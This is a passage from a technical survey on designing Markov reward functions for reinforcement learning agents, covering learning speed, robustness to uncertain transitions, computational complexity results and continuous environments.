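Learning speed mostly followed these numbers. The two reward functions with step penalties and no subgoals performed about equally well, and both beat the reward for the goal alone. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons had shown in 1993 why penalties can help. If the agent's value estimates all start at 0 and only reaching the goal gives a reward, the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. With penalties, every action it has tried looks worse than those it hasn't, so it explores systematically. This advantage depends on the initial estimates, because an agent that starts with high estimates would also have a reason to try new actions under the goal reward.

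The subgoal rewards were meant to help the agent, but it learned more slowly with them than without any subgoals. The subgoals are three states apart, and entering one gives a reward of −0.7 instead of −1. An agent that has just passed a subgoal can step back onto it for −0.7 or carry on for −1. At the far left, the benefit of moving towards the goal barely outweighs this difference. The rewards chosen by the program rise gradually towards the goal, and the agent learned significantly faster with them than with the constant subgoal reward.

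When every state had its own reward, the program produced a jagged pattern that rises as steeply as possible from state to state while staying between −1 and 1. All the intermediate rewards are negative, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. Sowerby and colleagues also tried a second reward function that gave every state its own reward, but they chose this one for its tiny action gap. It performed much worse, which shows that frequent rewards are not enough to make learning fast.

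### Rewards that are both sparse and informative

A reward for every state may also be hard for a person to check. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze's thesis, tries to balance this against learning speed. It starts from a reward function that already defines the task but may be slow to learn from. A teacher who knows the optimal policy then designs a replacement with three properties:

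- *invariance*, meaning that the policies optimal under the new rewards were also optimal under the old ones;
- *informativeness*, meaning that the rewards help the agent tell good actions from bad ones early on;
- *sparseness*, or more generally a simple structure that people can interpret.

Devidze treats invariance as a constraint and informativeness as the objective. The tests measured informativeness at horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, so that good actions would stand out to both short-sighted and far-sighted learners. This resembles the subjective discount, but it uses several horizons at once.

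Sparseness is difficult because Alice can use a linear program to limit the sum of the absolute rewards, but not the number of non-zero rewards. Limiting that number requires choosing where to put the rewards, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly. The thesis tests its method, EXPRD, with a budget of 5 in two environments: a 7 × 7 grid of rooms, and a line on which the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal.

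A later version, EXPADARD, revises the rewards as the agent learns. Three learners with different starting policies each get their own rewards. This may well teach faster than a fixed reward function, but it requires the teacher to observe the learner's current policy. The rewards are also no longer a single Markov reward function, so EXPADARD doesn't solve Alice's original problem.

### How much the learning experiments show

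In the slippery-grid experiment by Abel and colleagues, described earlier, Q-learning came closer to an acceptable policy with the designed rewards than with the usual ones. The runs were short, with 250 episodes of 10 steps each. The agent took a random action 20% of the time and used a constant learning rate of 0.1.

The comparison favours the designed rewards partly because of how Abel and colleagues measured progress. They counted the states along the path the agent would take where its policy differed from the nearest acceptable policy, and they had built the designed rewards from those same acceptable policies. An agent that perfectly learned the different behaviour favoured by the usual rewards would therefore still lose points.

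Isolating learning speed requires comparing reward functions with the same optimal policies. Sowerby and colleagues did this with their 5,000 random reward functions and in the chain. They also measured progress against the target policy, but that policy was optimal under every reward function they compared. Their evidence that the choice of rewards affects learning speed is therefore stronger, although it comes from two tiny environments and almost entirely from Q-learning. They mention that preliminary results with R-max, an algorithm that explores by assuming unfamiliar actions are highly rewarding, suggest the findings are more general.

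Kim and colleagues ran a newer and larger test in 2026, on 20 × 20 grids with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best value under the recovered rewards by 0.389 on average. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. For a standard method that fits one reward function to all the demonstrations, it barely decreased, from 0.564 to 0.550. These results support choosing rewards by their gap over a baseline policy when demonstrations are imperfect, but the test did not measure how quickly an agent could learn from the rewards.

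## Uncertain transition probabilities and several environments

Every program so far has required Alice to know the transition probabilities of one environment exactly. She may instead know only that the agent will act in one of several environments, or she may have estimated the probabilities from data. Abel and colleagues handle a finite list of known environments and leave imprecisely known environments to future work.

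### One program for a list of environments

Suppose the environments E₁, …, Eₙ have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Alice computes the visitation vectors in each one as before, then puts all the constraints into a single program with one reward vector R and one ε. For a policy ordering, she requires

R · (ρᵢ − ρᵢ′) ≥ ε for every environment Eᵢ and every pair in which π ranks above π′,

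where ρᵢ and ρᵢ′ are the vectors of π and π′ in Eᵢ. According to Proposition 4.6 in the 2021 paper, this finds a reward function that realises the task in every listed environment if one exists. The number of unknowns stays the same. The largest ε can only fall or stay the same as the list grows, because it is limited by the environment with the smallest margin.

For a SOAP, the set of neighbouring policies is the same in every environment because it depends only on which actions the policies take, but the policies' values depend on the environment. Under equal realisation, the good policies must therefore have equal value within each environment, but that value can differ between environments, for example 5 in one and 8 in another. For the same reason, the threshold form of the range program needs a separate threshold for each environment.

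Trajectory orderings are easier to handle because a trajectory's count vector depends on the discount but not on the transition probabilities. If the environments share a discount and Alice gives the same trajectory ordering in each, the constraints are identical, so a reward function that satisfies them in one environment satisfies them in all.

### Realisable in each environment but not in both

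Theorem 4.7 states that a task defined by a set of acceptable policies can be realisable in each of two environments even though no single reward function realises it in both. The proof uses three states and two actions. From s₀, either action leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability ½ each. In environment X, a₁ then keeps the agent in its current state, and a₂ moves it to the other of s₁ and s₂. In environment Y, these two effects are swapped. The acceptable policies are the two that take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, with either action allowed in s₀.

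In X, the accepted policies bring the agent to s₁ and keep it there. In Y, they bring it to s₂. If rewards depend only on the state, the accepted policies beat each neighbour by

γ² [R(s₁) − R(s₂)] / (2(1 − γ))

in X, and by the negative of this in Y. The two margins sum to 0, so they can't both be positive.

The table gives start-state values for γ = 0.95. The state rewards are 1 in s₁, −1 in s₂ and 0 in s₀. The action rewards are 1 for each approved action and 0 otherwise. Both actions are approved in s₀.

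| Actions in s₁ and s₂ | Accepted? | State rewards, X | State rewards, Y | Action rewards, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | yes | 18.05 | −18.05 | 20 |
| a₁, a₁ | no | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| a₂, a₂ | no | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| a₂, a₁ | no | −18.05 | 18.05 | 1 |

The action rewards realise the task in both environments, so the conflict disappears once rewards may depend on actions. Abel and colleagues say that their proof assumes rewards on states, and they only suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs and on transitions.

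For policy orderings the suspicion is correct, and two states are enough to show it. Take the earlier variant in which a₂ keeps the agent in s₁. In its mirror image, a₁ and a₂ exchange effects in s₁. Alice wants the agent to repeat in s₁ whatever it does in s₀, so she ranks π₁₁ above π₁₂ and π₂₂ above π₂₁. With γ = 0.5, the variant requires

⅓ R(s₀, a₁) + ⅔ R(s₁, a₁) > R(s₁, a₂) > ⅓ R(s₀, a₂) + ⅔ R(s₁, a₁),

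and therefore R(s₀, a₁) > R(s₀, a₂). Rewards of 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ in s₀, with 0 for both in s₁, are a solution. In the mirror image, the same calculation gives R(s₀, a₂) > R(s₀, a₁), so no reward function works in both. Transition rewards don't help, because the rewards in s₁ cancel out of the argument and the transitions from s₀ are the same in both environments.

Equal realisation of a SOAP is safer. If every policy visits every state in each environment, any set with an equal realisation is defined by a list of allowed actions, so the earlier reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest works in all of the environments. For these tasks, Alice therefore doesn't need to know which of the environments the agent will inhabit. Abel and colleagues conclude from Theorem 4.7 that she must know this precisely, but that holds only for some other tasks.

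Such a reward function preserves the actions, which may not be what Alice cares about. If she accepted those policies in X because they bring the agent to s₁, then in Y she should instead accept the policies that take a₂ in s₁ and a₁ in s₂. The state rewards in the table realise both tasks. She can find these rewards with the same program, since constraints from different environments can be stacked even when the tasks differ.

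### The margin as an error budget

Now suppose there is one environment, but Alice has only estimates of its visitation vectors. Let δ be a bound on the L1 error of each vector (the sum of the absolute errors in its entries). If rewards lie between −1 and 1, each policy's estimated value is off by at most δ, and the difference between two values is off by at most 2δ. If the program finds a margin of ε, every strict comparison holds by at least ε − 2δ under the true vectors, so Alice can accept the rewards if ε > 2δ.

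A smaller ε does not establish whether the task is realisable, since even a reported value of 0 implies only that the largest true margin is at most 2δ. If the largest true margin is above 4δ, the program will always report more than 2δ.

One way to get δ is to estimate the transition probabilities and apply the matrix formula to them. If the estimated distribution over next states has an L1 error of at most η for every state-action pair, the flow equations give

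δ ≤ γη / (1 − γ)².

This is 2η at γ = 0.5 but 380η at γ = 0.95. In the original two-state example, where π₁₁ was the only acceptable policy and ε was 4/3, Alice's rewards work for any δ below 2/3, and so for any η below 1/3. They still work if each action moves the agent to the other state with a probability above 5/6 instead of 1.

This guarantee is conservative. One of the solutions found earlier, (1, 0, 1, −1), gives π₁₁ the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so π₁₁ has the highest value in any environment where every policy visits both states.

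Alice can instead run each policy N times for H steps and average the discounted counts. Stopping after H steps omits discounted visits totaling γᴴ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the full total is 20, and the omitted part is about 0.0007 for H = 200, 2.6 for H = 40 and 7.2 for H = 20.

The effect of the omission depends on what happens after the cut. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learned rewards from estimated visitation vectors in random ten-state environments. They used this discount and 20 steps, so their vectors omit 36% of the visits. In the 2026 grid experiment, Kim and colleagues used 40 steps. The longest route to the goal takes 38 moves, so the cut removes only time spent in the terminal state.

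For a deterministic policy, sampling adds an expected L1 error of at most √(|S|/N)/(1 − γ). With probability at least 1 − p, the actual error exceeds this bound by no more than √(2 ln(1/p)/N)/(1 − γ). Kim, Zhang and colleagues give a guarantee of similar form, with one term proportional to √(|S||A|/N) and another to γᴴ.

Environment X shows why Alice should consider the length of runs as well as their number when dividing her budget. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of 1 for approved actions and −1 for the others, the margin is 19, the largest possible. If Alice stops each run after 20 steps, the estimated margin falls to about 11.8, while truncation alone allows an error of 2 × 7.17, or about 14.3. Because this error exceeds the estimated margin, the test can't confirm the task, however many runs she makes.

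With 200 steps, truncation hardly matters. To be sure in advance that the reported margin will pass, she needs δ below 19/4 = 4.75. She has to estimate six policies, the two acceptable ones and their four neighbours. For 95% confidence in all six together, the bounds above require 414 runs of each policy.

### Why equality constraints are fragile

Even a small error in the transition probabilities can break a tie between policies. In the original two-state example, the rewards (1, 0, 1, −1) also realised the ordering with π₁₁ first, π₁₂ and π₂₁ tied for second, and π₂₂ last. Suppose that each action in s₁ actually fails to move the agent 10% of the time. The discounted visits to the two states change from 1.33 and 0.67 to 1.31 and 0.69. Every strict comparison still holds by at least 1.31, but π₂₁ now beats π₁₂ by 0.07.

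Errors can also make the program reject good rewards. In the slippery grid with two allowed moves per cell, equal realisation gives 511 equations for the 512 good policies. Only 9 of these equations are independent if the vectors are exact, but up to 18 can be independent if Alice estimates each vector from separate runs. With 18 independent equations, the rewards of all 18 allowed moves would have to equal the terminal reward of 0. She could still give −1 to the forbidden moves, but all the other solutions would be lost. In a policy ordering with many ties, errors may eliminate every solution, so that the program returns ε = 0 even though the task is realisable.

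Kim, Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty, because an equation with estimated coefficients may exclude the true solution. They replace their equations with inequalities that permit a small deviation. Alice can do the same for a tie between π and π′ by requiring

−2δ ≤ R · (ρ − ρ′) ≤ 2δ,

with the estimated vectors. Every reward function that truly realises the tie remains feasible, but the true values may now differ by up to 4δ. For each strict gap to be larger than any difference between supposedly tied policies, the reported ε must exceed 6δ. When the tie comes from a list of allowed actions, she can avoid the problem by giving exactly 0 to every allowed action, which makes the good policies tie whatever the transition probabilities are.

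### Environments that Alice cannot list

If there are too many possible environments to list, Alice can describe them with an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of all transition probabilities within a fixed distance of an estimate. The book's main problem is to find the policy with the best worst-case return when the rewards are known. Alice instead needs to find rewards under which her comparisons hold in every environment in the uncertainty set. Each environment adds linear constraints, so the suitable rewards still form a convex set, but there are infinitely many constraints.

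Alice can use the error budget to avoid this. If every member of the set is within η of the estimate, she can solve a program for the estimate alone, provided that its ε exceeds 2γη/(1 − γ)². If the set is too wide for that, she can sample some members and stack their constraints, as one might sample states in a continuous environment, but this guarantees nothing for the members she leaves out.

Most recent work on whether rewards carry over to new environments concerns rewards inferred from an expert. The main difficulty there also affects Alice. For any numbers Φ(s), she can add

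Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′), summing over s′,

to every R(s, a). This change, known as potential shaping, raises every policy's start-state value by Φ(s₀), so it affects no comparison. But the added amount depends on the transition probabilities. In another environment it no longer cancels, and it can change which policy is best. A program for one environment may return any of these versions.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which a reward that fits the expert in training transfers badly to a new environment. The expert earns 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The negative of this reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in a training environment where actions don't affect the next state, and almost perfectly in one where a single action affects it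 slightly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to leave the rewarding state. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, an agent that maximises the negated reward leaves whenever it can, and earns 5 under the true reward out of a possible 9.5.

They prove that a reward inferred from two environments transfers to any other environment if the two differ enough, as measured by an angle between their sets of potential-shaping changes. A reward inferred from one environment transfers only to similar ones. Both results assume that the expert also earns a bonus for acting randomly, so that its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult without that assumption.

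The choice of training environments therefore matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments to watch the expert in. In one test, the learner had 100 demonstrations and ten varied environments with 20 states each. The worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.196 when the learner took the ten in turn, and 0.126 when it always picked the one expected to be most informative. More data can't remove all of the loss, because some features of the reward may not affect behaviour in any of the available environments. In a separate maze test, the learner often picked mazes with no route to a goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, the learner can infer that all the cells the expert can reach are equally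 rewarding.

For Alice, this suggests listing environments in which the actions have clearly different effects, since near-copies add almost the same constraints again.

Another approach is to prepare for the worst reward that fits the feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists planning in a new environment as one application of this approach. If the output must be a reward function, the best choice by this standard may not itself fit the feedback. That is acceptable for someone guessing an expert's reward, but Alice would be breaking one of her own constraints.

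*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) separates the error in the inferred reward from the error in the new environment's estimated transitions. Inferring the reward first and then planning passes the reward error directly into the plan. Solving both problems together removes the first-order effect of the reward error. Alice chooses her rewards instead of inferring them, so she has only the transition error.

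## Computational complexity in finite environments

The examples so far have been small enough to check by hand. Whether the method works for larger ones depends on how quickly the computation grows as the environment and the task get larger.

Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that an algorithm can solve REWARDDESIGN in polynomial time for any finite environment and any SOAP, policy ordering or trajectory ordering, provided that each reward can take infinitely many values.

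Their Corollary 4.4 shows that an algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether any Markov reward function realises the task. This follows directly for policy and trajectory orderings, because the program's constraints express the task exactly. For SOAPs, the proof also needs the neighbour argument, because the program has no constraints for most of the bad policies.

### What the linear program costs

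Alice first solves one system of |S| linear equations for each policy in the program. Ordinary elimination takes about |S|³ operations per system. The eleven-cell grid task with two allowed moves per cell needs 5,120 systems, or about seven million operations, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. She can reduce the work by reusing results. A neighbour's transition matrix differs from a good policy's in only one row, and updating a known inverse for that row takes about |S|² operations.

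Next she writes the constraints. An ordering needs one constraint per comparison. A SOAP with G acceptable policies needs at most G(|S|(|A| − 1) + 1) constraints, for both equal realisation and the threshold form of range realisation.

For a policy ordering with N comparisons, Abel and colleagues give a running time roughly proportional to N for computing the visitation vectors and N³ for solving the linear program. The first estimate leaves out the |S|³ operations per policy. The second leaves out the length of the numbers, although the standard polynomial-time methods for linear programming take longer when the coefficients have more digits. Neither omission affects the theorem. If the transition probabilities and γ are rational, each entry of a visitation vector is a ratio of two determinants, and the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

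The proof also states that N is at most |A|^|S|, the number of policies. This bound holds if Alice ranks the policies from best to worst, but not for every partial ordering. For example, if every policy in one half ranks above every policy in the other half, N is a quarter of the square of the number of policies. This does not invalidate the theorem either, because the comparisons are part of the input.

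### The length of the written task

That last point also limits what the theorem guarantees. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, so ranking them all takes 1,048,575 comparisons. If solving the program takes N³ operations, a machine that does a trillion operations per second would need about two weeks, and each extra state would multiply the time by 64.

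In practice the solver is much faster than this, because the program has only 41 unknowns (40 rewards and ε). Each iteration of an interior-point method takes about two billion operations, and a few dozen iterations are usually enough. It is harder for Alice to produce a million comparisons that she believes. With thirty states there are about 10¹⁸ policies, too many to list. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the list can still take time exponential in the number of states.

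Writing the task more compactly sometimes solves this problem. Suppose Alice allows two of the four actions in each of thirty states. Her 60 entries represent more than a billion acceptable policies, and Algorithm 1 would have to go through these policies one by one. She doesn't need the algorithm if she accepts every policy that never takes a forbidden action, because rewards of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest still work.

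Other short descriptions make the problem much harder. Suppose the agent cycles through a list of states whatever it does, with two actions in each, and Alice describes the acceptable policies with a logical formula. She accepts a policy if it meets either of these conditions:

- it takes a₁ in s₀;
- it uses each action once in s₁ and s₂, and its actions in the remaining states satisfy some formula φ.

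If nothing satisfies φ, the task is "take a₁ in s₀", which is easy to realise. If some choice of actions satisfies φ, fixing that choice and taking a₂ in s₀ leaves the XOR task in s₁ and s₂, which no Markov reward can realise. An algorithm that decides whether such tasks are realisable would therefore also decide whether φ is satisfiable. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so Corollary 4.4 doesn't extend to tasks written as formulas unless P = NP.

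### Rewards limited to a few values

The condition in Theorem 4.3 matters if Alice can choose only from a fixed set of rewards, such as 0 and 1. Theorem 4.5 states that a version of REWARDDESIGN with finitely many reward outputs is NP-hard. The formal definition in the appendix omits the restriction to finitely many outputs, and without it a linear program would solve the problem, but the proof restricts rewards to 0 and 1.

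The proof uses monotone 3-SAT, a known NP-hard problem. A formula contains several clauses, each joining three variables with "or". Each clause is either positive, with no variable negated ("x or y or z"), or negative, with all three negated ("not x or not y or not z"). The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Abel and colleagues turn any such formula into a reward-design task. The agent makes a single choice in the start state. Each action leads with fixed probabilities to terminal states, and the reward depends only on which one the agent reaches. A policy is therefore an action, and its value is the average reward of the states it leads to. There are two special terminal states, F and T, and one terminal state for each literal, meaning a variable or its negation. A literal's reward is 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false.

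| Action | Leads to | Required ranking | Effect when rewards are 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | F | below t | F has reward 0 |
| t | T | above f | T has reward 1 |
| One for each variable x | x or not-x, ½ each | above f and below t | exactly one of x and not-x has reward 1 |
| One for each positive clause | its three literals, ⅓ each | above f | at least one of the three has reward 1 |
| One for each negative clause | its three literals, ⅓ each | above f | at least one of the three has reward 1 |

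If only x is true in the clause "x or y or z", the clause's action has a value of ⅓, which is higher than f's value of 0. If all three variables are false, the action has a value of 0 and ties with f, so the required ranking fails. The ranking therefore holds exactly when the clause is true.

With n variables and m clauses, the task has only 2n + m + 1 comparisons. Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy every comparison exactly when they correspond to an assignment that satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for Alice's problem would therefore also solve monotone 3-SAT quickly. A proposed reward function is easy to check, so the version with rewards of 0 and 1 is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

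In the last row of the table, the action for a negative clause must rank above f. The published proof mistakenly requires it to rank below t, which only ensures that at least one of not-x, not-y and not-z has reward 0. At least one of x, y and z is then true, which is the condition for the positive clause. Making every variable true would then satisfy the whole task for any formula, so the reduction would prove nothing. The corrected version works even for clauses that mix negated and unnegated variables, so the formula doesn't need to be monotone.

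The problem is no longer hard if Alice may use any real number as a reward. She can give F a reward of 0, T a reward of 1 and every literal state a reward of ½. Every variable action and every clause action then has a value of ½, which is strictly between 0 and 1, so all the comparisons hold even if the formula can't be satisfied. The linear program can find this solution quickly because it doesn't have to determine which literals are true.

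The reduction therefore also fails for a menu of 0, ½ and 1, although the theorem is stated for finite outputs in general. An extra step extends it to any fixed menu of k values, where k is at least three. Alice adds k terminal states, each with its own action, and ranks them strictly from lowest to highest, which forces them to take the k values in order. She uses the lowest two as F and T. She then gives each literal state an action that leads straight to it, and ranks this action below the one for the third terminal state. The literals can now take only the two lowest values, which replace 0 and 1.

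### Finite outputs and finite environments

Restricting rewards to a finite menu is different from having a finite environment. In a finite environment, any single reward function R(s, a) takes at most |S||A| different values, and the solution with ½ uses only three. Theorem 4.3 requires that Alice can choose those values freely. The environments in the reduction are also finite, with at most as many behaviorally distinct policies as actions, but the problem is still hard when rewards must come from a finite menu. Infinite environments have a separate difficulty, since their linear programs can have infinitely many unknowns.

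In the two-state example, the menu of allowed reward values determines whether the task is possible. The ordering that puts π₁₁ first, π₁₂ and π₂₁ tied for second, and π₂₂ last requires g₁ = 2g₀ > 0. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, g₀ and g₁ can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the task is impossible. Adding ½ to the menu makes it possible, with rewards (½, 0, 1, 0).

Computers can store only finitely many numbers, so in a sense every reward comes from a finite menu. This rarely matters if the menu is fine enough. Suppose the menu covers −1 to 1 in steps of h, and Alice rounds each reward in her solution to the nearest value. The difference between any two policies changes by at most h/(1 − γ), so every strict comparison survives if

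h < ε(1 − γ).

When π₁₁ is the only acceptable policy, ε is 4/3 and γ is 0.5, so any spacing h below 2/3 works. The reward values −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 are ½ apart, which is close enough. However, rounding rewards can break ties unless the ties come from identical rewards.

If the menu is too coarse for this, Alice can use integer programming, which is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, or try every combination of rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two-state example has only 16 reward functions. The grid has 36 state-action pairs where the agent has a choice, so it has about 69 billion reward functions.

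### The cheapest change to existing rewards

Alice may also have to modify an existing reward function while keeping the changes small. Banihashem and colleagues study this problem for tasks that specify which actions are allowed in each state. As before, every policy within a fixed distance of the optimum must be acceptable. Among the rewards that ensure this, Alice wants those closest to the existing ones, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes. The full problem also gives credit for policies that do well under the existing rewards, but the problem is hard even without this credit.

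Finding a suitable reward function is easy. The rewards of 0 and −1, which Skalse and Abate also use to prove their allowed-actions test, work if Alice makes the penalty large enough that a policy falls short by the required margin even when it takes a forbidden action only in a rarely visited state. Suitable rewards exist whenever there is at least one acceptable policy.

Finding the cheapest reward function is NP-hard, and so is coming reasonably close. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the lowest cost is at most some number ξ or more than

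ξ √((|S||A|)^(1−p)).

For an environment with 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.1, the factor is about 63. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum in every environment. The result holds for any fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1 and any fixed positive distance.

The proof starts from the exact cover problem: given 3k elements and a collection of three-element sets, decide whether some k of the sets together contain every element. The corresponding environment has one state for each element and one for each set. In an element's state, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to any set that contains the element. Under the existing rewards, the values of these allowed moves don't exceed the value of the forbidden action by the required margin. Alice can fix this for all three elements of a set at once by raising the reward in that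 set's state by 1.

One more state stops her from raising the rewards of too many sets. In that state, a forbidden action leads to a set chosen at random, and the action becomes too attractive if the increases add up to much more than k. If an exact cover exists, she raises the rewards of its k sets, at a cost of √k. If none exists, she has to change rewards elsewhere, at a very high cost because the environment contains so many copies of the other states.

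Forcing a single target policy is much easier. If every policy visits every state, Alice only has to make the target outperform its neighbouring policies by the required margin. These conditions are linear in the rewards and the cost is convex, so a standard solver can find the minimum. If some policies don't visit every state, Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximation and a bound on its extra cost.

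The hard part of the original problem is therefore choosing which acceptable policy to make optimal. In the grid with two allowed moves per cell, Alice could try all 512 policies as targets, but with thirty states there would be over a billion. Banihashem and colleagues use a local search instead. It starts with the acceptable policy that does best under the existing rewards, then tries ruling out that policy's actions one at a time and keeps any change that improves the objective.

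They tested the search in three small navigation environments, with an objective that combined cost and performance. Lower scores are better.

| Environment | Best acceptable policy as target | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Actions that could be hacked | 14.96 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 7.92 |

The search can't do worse than its starting point, but it may miss the optimum.

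The problem also becomes tractable if actions don't affect transitions. Alice can then treat each state separately and favour the allowed action with the highest existing reward, since this requires the smallest change to the rewards. In the two-state example, which has this property, suppose the existing rewards are 1 for a₂ and 0 for a₁ in both states. Alice forbids a₂ everywhere and wants π₁₁ to beat every other policy by at least 2/3. The discounted visits to s₀ and s₁ are 4/3 and 2/3, so the reward for a₁ must exceed the reward for a₂ by at least ½ in s₀ and at least 1 in s₁.

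Action a₁ currently earns 1 less than the other action in each state. The smallest correction raises the reward for a₁ and lowers the reward for the other action by the same amount in each state. This gives the rewards (¾, ¼, 1, 0), at a Euclidean distance of about 1.77 from the current ones. The simple rewards (0, −1, 0, −1) also meet the requirement, but their distance is 2.83.

### Limited budgets and unknown agents

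In other versions of the problem, the agent has its own rewards and the designer can only add bonuses. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) give the designer her own reward function and a budget for the total bonuses she offers. They prove that choosing bonuses that lead the agent to the policy best for her is NP-hard, even when she knows the agent's rewards, because the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) is a special case.

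Suppose the agent is equally likely to face any of three decisions. Persuading it uses 3, 2 and 2 units of the budget, respectively, and brings benefits of 5, 3 and 3. With a budget of 4 units, persuading it on the most valuable decision brings a benefit of 5, while persuading it on the other two brings 6. The number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also give efficient approximations for two kinds of environment. If the states form a tree, so that each has only one predecessor, a slightly larger budget is enough to match the best result possible with the original budget. If transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed, their algorithm comes close to the best result, also with a slightly larger budget.

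In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) drop the budget and look for the cheapest way to lead an agent to a set of target states with the highest possible probability. The agent considers only its immediate reward, including any bonus. If the designer knows the agent's own rewards, she can solve the problem in polynomial time. If she knows only a finite list that contains them and wants to minimise the worst-case cost, the decision version is NP-complete when she must offer one fixed bonus for each state-action pair. When bonuses can depend on the history, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in polynomial memory. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if one of the possible agents always demands more than the others.

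*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* leaves the complexity of constructing several reward functions with thresholds to future work. Checking whether suitable rewards exist is straightforward. They exist unless some bad policy's visitation vector is a mixture of the good policies' vectors, which can be tested with one linear program per bad policy. Finding the smallest number of reward functions is a separate problem.

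### Problem variants and their complexity

In this table, "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the task as Alice writes it, and rewards can be any real numbers unless otherwise noted.

| Problem | Complexity | Method or source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP, policy ordering or trajectory ordering, written out in full | polynomial | linear program |
| The same task in a finite list of environments | polynomial | one program with all the constraints |
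| Allowed actions in each state, any suitable rewards | polynomial | 0 for allowed actions, −1 for others |
| SOAP described by a logical formula | not polynomial unless P = NP | includes deciding whether a formula can be satisfied |
| Policy ordering, rewards of 0 and 1 only | NP-complete | 3-SAT |
| Smallest total violation of an impossible task | polynomial | linear program |
| Largest number of satisfied comparisons | NP-hard | choosing which comparisons to drop |
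| One target policy, smallest change to existing rewards, every policy visits every state | polynomial | convex program |
| Allowed actions, smallest change to existing rewards | NP-hard, even to approximate | choosing which acceptable policy to favour |
| The same, when actions do not affect transitions | polynomial | each state separately |
| Best use of a bonus budget, agent's rewards known | NP-hard | knapsack |
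| Cheapest fixed bonuses, agent's rewards unknown | NP-complete | one set of bonuses for every possible agent |
| Cheapest history-dependent bonuses, agent's rewards unknown | PSPACE-hard | offers adapt to what the agent has done |

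## Continuous and very large environments

The polynomial-time theorem covers only finite environments, and Abel and colleagues leave all others to future work. This excludes environments where a robot's joint angles or a car's speed can take any value in a range. The theorem does apply to chess, which is finite, but a program with one unknown per state-action pair would be far too large to write down.

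### What changes when states or actions are continuous

In a continuous environment, the reward is a function with infinitely many values, so there are infinitely many unknowns. There are also uncountably many policies to compare. A visitation distribution can no longer be a list of numbers, so it becomes a measure, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each region B of the state-action space:

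μ(B) = Σ γᵗ Pr((Sₜ, Aₜ) ∈ B), summing over t.

A policy's value is the integral of R with respect to μ. This is linear in R, so reward design is still a linear program, but an infinite linear program.

The neighbour shortcut fails in a continuous state space. The agent usually has zero probability of landing on any one exact state, so changing the action in a single state has no effect, and a good policy ties with all its neighbours.

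### Why the margin vanishes

Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and moves to a uniformly random point x between 0 and 1. It takes a₁ or a₂ there, and the run ends. Alice wants a₁ when x is below ½ and a₂ otherwise. She gives a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. The discount factor is γ = 0.5.

A policy that switches at ½ + h instead of ½ is wrong with probability h, so its value is lower by 2 × ½ × h = h. Since h can be arbitrarily small, no positive ε separates the target from all the other policies. The reward still does what Alice wants, because any policy with a positive probability of error is strictly worse than the target.

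The same thing happens with any bounded reward when the target's visits are spread over a continuum. If a policy differs from the target only in some region of states, the two behave identically until the agent first enters that region. With rewards between −1 and 1, their values therefore differ by at most 2η/(1 − γ), where η is the target's discounted visits to the region. Alice can always find a region with a smaller η.

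Continuous actions cause a similar problem even with two states. Suppose the actions in the two-state example are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Alice wants 0 in both states. If the reward for action a is −a, a policy that takes h in s₀ and 0 in s₁ loses only 4h/3. She could restore a margin of 4/3 with a reward of 1 for exactly 0 and −1 for everything else. But an agent that tries actions at random would almost certainly never try exactly 0, so it would get −1 every time and learn nothing.

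In a finite environment, a largest ε of 0 proves that a task is impossible, but here the largest ε can also be 0 for possible tasks. Researchers have instead used either a margin in each state, which doesn't shrink when the agent rarely visits the state, or a slack variable that measures how far the wanted policy may fall short of the optimum.

### Features and sampled states

Ng and Russell had already considered infinite state spaces in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features,

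R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + αₙφₙ(s).

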